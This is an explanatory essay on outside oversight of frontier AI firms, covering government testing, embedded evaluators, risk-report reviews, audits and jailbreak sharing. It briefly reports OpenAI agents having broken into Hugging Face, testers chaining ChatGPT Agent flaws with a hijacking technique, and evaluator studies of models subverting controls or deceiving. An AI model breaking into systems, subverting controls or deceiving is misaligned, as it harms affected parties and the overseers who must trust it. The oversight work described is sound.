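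METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. The public still has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Misuse testing should cause fewer conflicts between disclosure and trade secrecy, because the number of hours a red team needed, or the share of dangerous biology requests that a classifier blocked, reveals very little about how to train a better model. A company that calls such figures trade secrets should explain what a rival could do with them.

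The public and most reviewers can't see classified information, but officials with security clearance can. Those officials could publish which version of the model they tested, how long they tested it, and whether they objected to its release, without revealing anything about weapons.

Evaluators need secrecy too, because a company that sees the test questions in advance can train its model or classifier on them, and a good score then proves little. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes tests that avoid this problem. Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote of one that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The secure computation took just over a minute for a confidential set of biosecurity questions, so computing time is no reason to avoid such tests.

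### Five kinds of outside check

| Check | Access | Independence | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Models before and after release, often without safeguards | Doesn't need the company's money, but usually needs its consent | How dangerous a model is, and whether testers can break a particular safeguard |
| Contracted evaluators | Whatever the contract allows | Weak if the company pays and approves the report | The answer to a narrow question |
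| Reviewers of a risk report | The report with few redactions, and answers to questions | Depends on who selects them and whether they can publish freely | Whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions |
| Evaluators inside the company | Internal systems, records and staff, within agreed limits | Depends on the same things, and on whether staff can speak freely | Problems that the company left out or didn't notice |
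| Audits required by law | Whatever the law requires | The company can't refuse, but may still choose and pay the auditor | Whether the company met its legal duties or followed its own rules |

### What government testers have done

In May 2026, CAISI, the US testing centre, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that build on earlier, renegotiated partnerships. The agreements allow testing before and after release, including in classified settings. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models.

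Developers often give the centre models with reduced safeguards or none, so that it can measure what the models can do. These tests provide little evidence about how well a company protects the version it sells, so the figure of 40 is not a count of safeguard checks.

The centre has also tested safeguards. The American and British institutes, under their earlier names, jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Their report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers biology, hacking, software development and the effectiveness of the model's safeguards.

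Another case shows why testers need time. In 2025, the American centre found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for a user. Its experts first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Testers with only a day or two might have reported the flaws as harmless.

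### Reviewing a company's own report

Under its policy, Anthropic gives external reviewers a nearly complete version of its risk reports and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. They assess the reasoning, list their disagreements and judge whether the public redactions are reasonable. They must protect confidential information, but otherwise they can publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review.

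These rules are weak on misuse because of when they apply. Anthropic has to arrange a full review only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. Crossing the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons isn't enough to require a review, just as it isn't enough to trigger Anthropic's promises to delay. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can still request a review when one isn't required.

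Some reviews have taken place without this requirement. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material METR had seen: five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. SecureBio published a pilot review of an earlier risk report and has since been reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

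A reviewer with access to internal data can discover that a public report is misleading. METR compared the public and private versions of the August report with other internal data and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The finding concerned the speed of research, not misuse, but a report on safeguards could have the same fault. A reviewer who saw only the report and the company's answers would probably miss a bad test result that the company had left out of both.

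### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, although both had promised them editorial independence. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve the full text.

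Ten days later, Anthropic announced that METR had begun work. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. METR has no access to customer data, which protects customers' privacy but probably also prevents METR from reading the flagged conversations that would show how well Anthropic catches misuse.

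Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier, so the specialists best placed to judge biological misuse have the weakest right to publish what they find. Anthropic has promised to consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review.

OpenAI described its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will work at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

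The fourth group, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

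These are useful projects, but they fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The projects concentrate on how models behave during training and internal use, so they will provide little evidence about whether a customer could get help with a weapon.

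Inside access is also less valuable if employees are afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, but even if it is right, its remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Apollo faces another obstacle, because its terms let it publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

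### From voluntary promises to legal duties

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its November agreements partly as a way of keeping this pledge. Since the company and the evaluator negotiate the terms, a six-week project with limited access may satisfy the accord.

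Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and California is to have a register of auditors. A register can help companies find qualified auditors and exclude obviously unsuitable ones, but it doesn't train more auditors. The European Commission requested information from developers in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers began. It can fine developers for incorrect or misleading answers, which makes its requests harder to evade than a voluntary evaluator's, but it still needs staff who can recognise a weak answer.

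### Too few auditors, and no agreed standard

Most evaluators are small nonprofits, though METR, the best known, is no longer short of money after raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. Experienced people are harder to find, and companies' fear of leaks makes the shortage worse. If each audit occupies a team of six for four months, as Apollo's pilot will, each team can do three audits a year, and four teams could cover ten developers. If every team then had to wait eight months before entering a rival company, it could do only one audit a year, and the ten developers would need ten teams. Companies have discussed a milder rule that would bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The EU's Code of Practice excuses developers that search for a qualified outside evaluator and can't find one.

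Outside reviewers also have little time. Three researchers who investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face had six days on site and far more material than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they considered less reliable than people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) uses this to argue that the study was incomplete. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the researchers themselves acknowledged the limitation. Testers who get a new model only days before its release are similarly short of time, and they also have to report before the launch.

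Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with published rules, but there are no agreed equivalents for AI safeguards. AVERI, an institute led by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has defined four levels of assurance for audits. Transluce will document the conditions of its work under the AEF-1 standard. Both help readers see how thorough a check was, but not how hard a safeguard should be to break. FAR.AI's minimum standard comes closer to specifying that, although it covers only known kinds of attack. Without a common standard, an auditor may have to judge a company against the company's own framework, which the company can rewrite.

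Another problem arises when the audited company pays the auditor, because an auditor that reports bad news may lose the next contract. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation by Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR and Transluce take no payment for this work, but they still depend on the companies for access and computing. A regulator could charge every developer a fee and assign the auditors itself, so that no company could choose a lenient one.

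### Warning competitors

A developer that discovers a new jailbreak can fix its own model without telling anyone. If the jailbreak also works on three other companies' models and each company takes another 30 days to discover it, attackers have an extra 90 model-days to use it. Promptly warning those companies could remove most of that time.

The company that sends the warning bears most of the burden, while the benefit goes mainly to other companies' customers and the public. The company admits that its model had a weakness, may reveal how its monitoring works, and could break privacy law if it passes on customers' data. Its lawyers may also worry about competition law, which restricts what rivals can tell each other about their products.

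In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. With such an agreement, companies can settle in advance what their staff may share, instead of asking lawyers about each jailbreak. Recipients could also use the forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks to judge how urgent a warning is. But the exchange is private, so outsiders can't easily tell how often companies use it. The forum could publish the number of warnings each year and the typical time to a fix, without describing any attack.

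### Following procedures is not the same as stopping attackers

About once a year, Anthropic has to commission a third-party review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The policy states that this review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

An audit can show that a company followed its rules without showing that its safeguards work. Suppose the rules require 500 hours of red-teaming, a written report and two executives' signatures before release. An auditor finds evidence of all three and concludes that the company complied. The red team could still have found a universal jailbreak after 12 hours, and the executives could have signed anyway. Conversely, a company with careless records could have an excellent classifier.

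A review of procedures is still worth having, because it can reveal tests that the company skipped, ran late or carried out on the wrong version. An auditor can learn more by repeating some of the tests. Suppose a company reports the results of 200 safeguard tests and 20 of them are wrong. If the auditor picks 20 of the 200 at random and repeats them, the sample has an 89% chance of including at least one wrong result. This would expose careless or dishonest reporting, but it can't reveal an attack that none of the 200 tests included. To find one, the auditor needs its own red team, with enough time to try new attacks.
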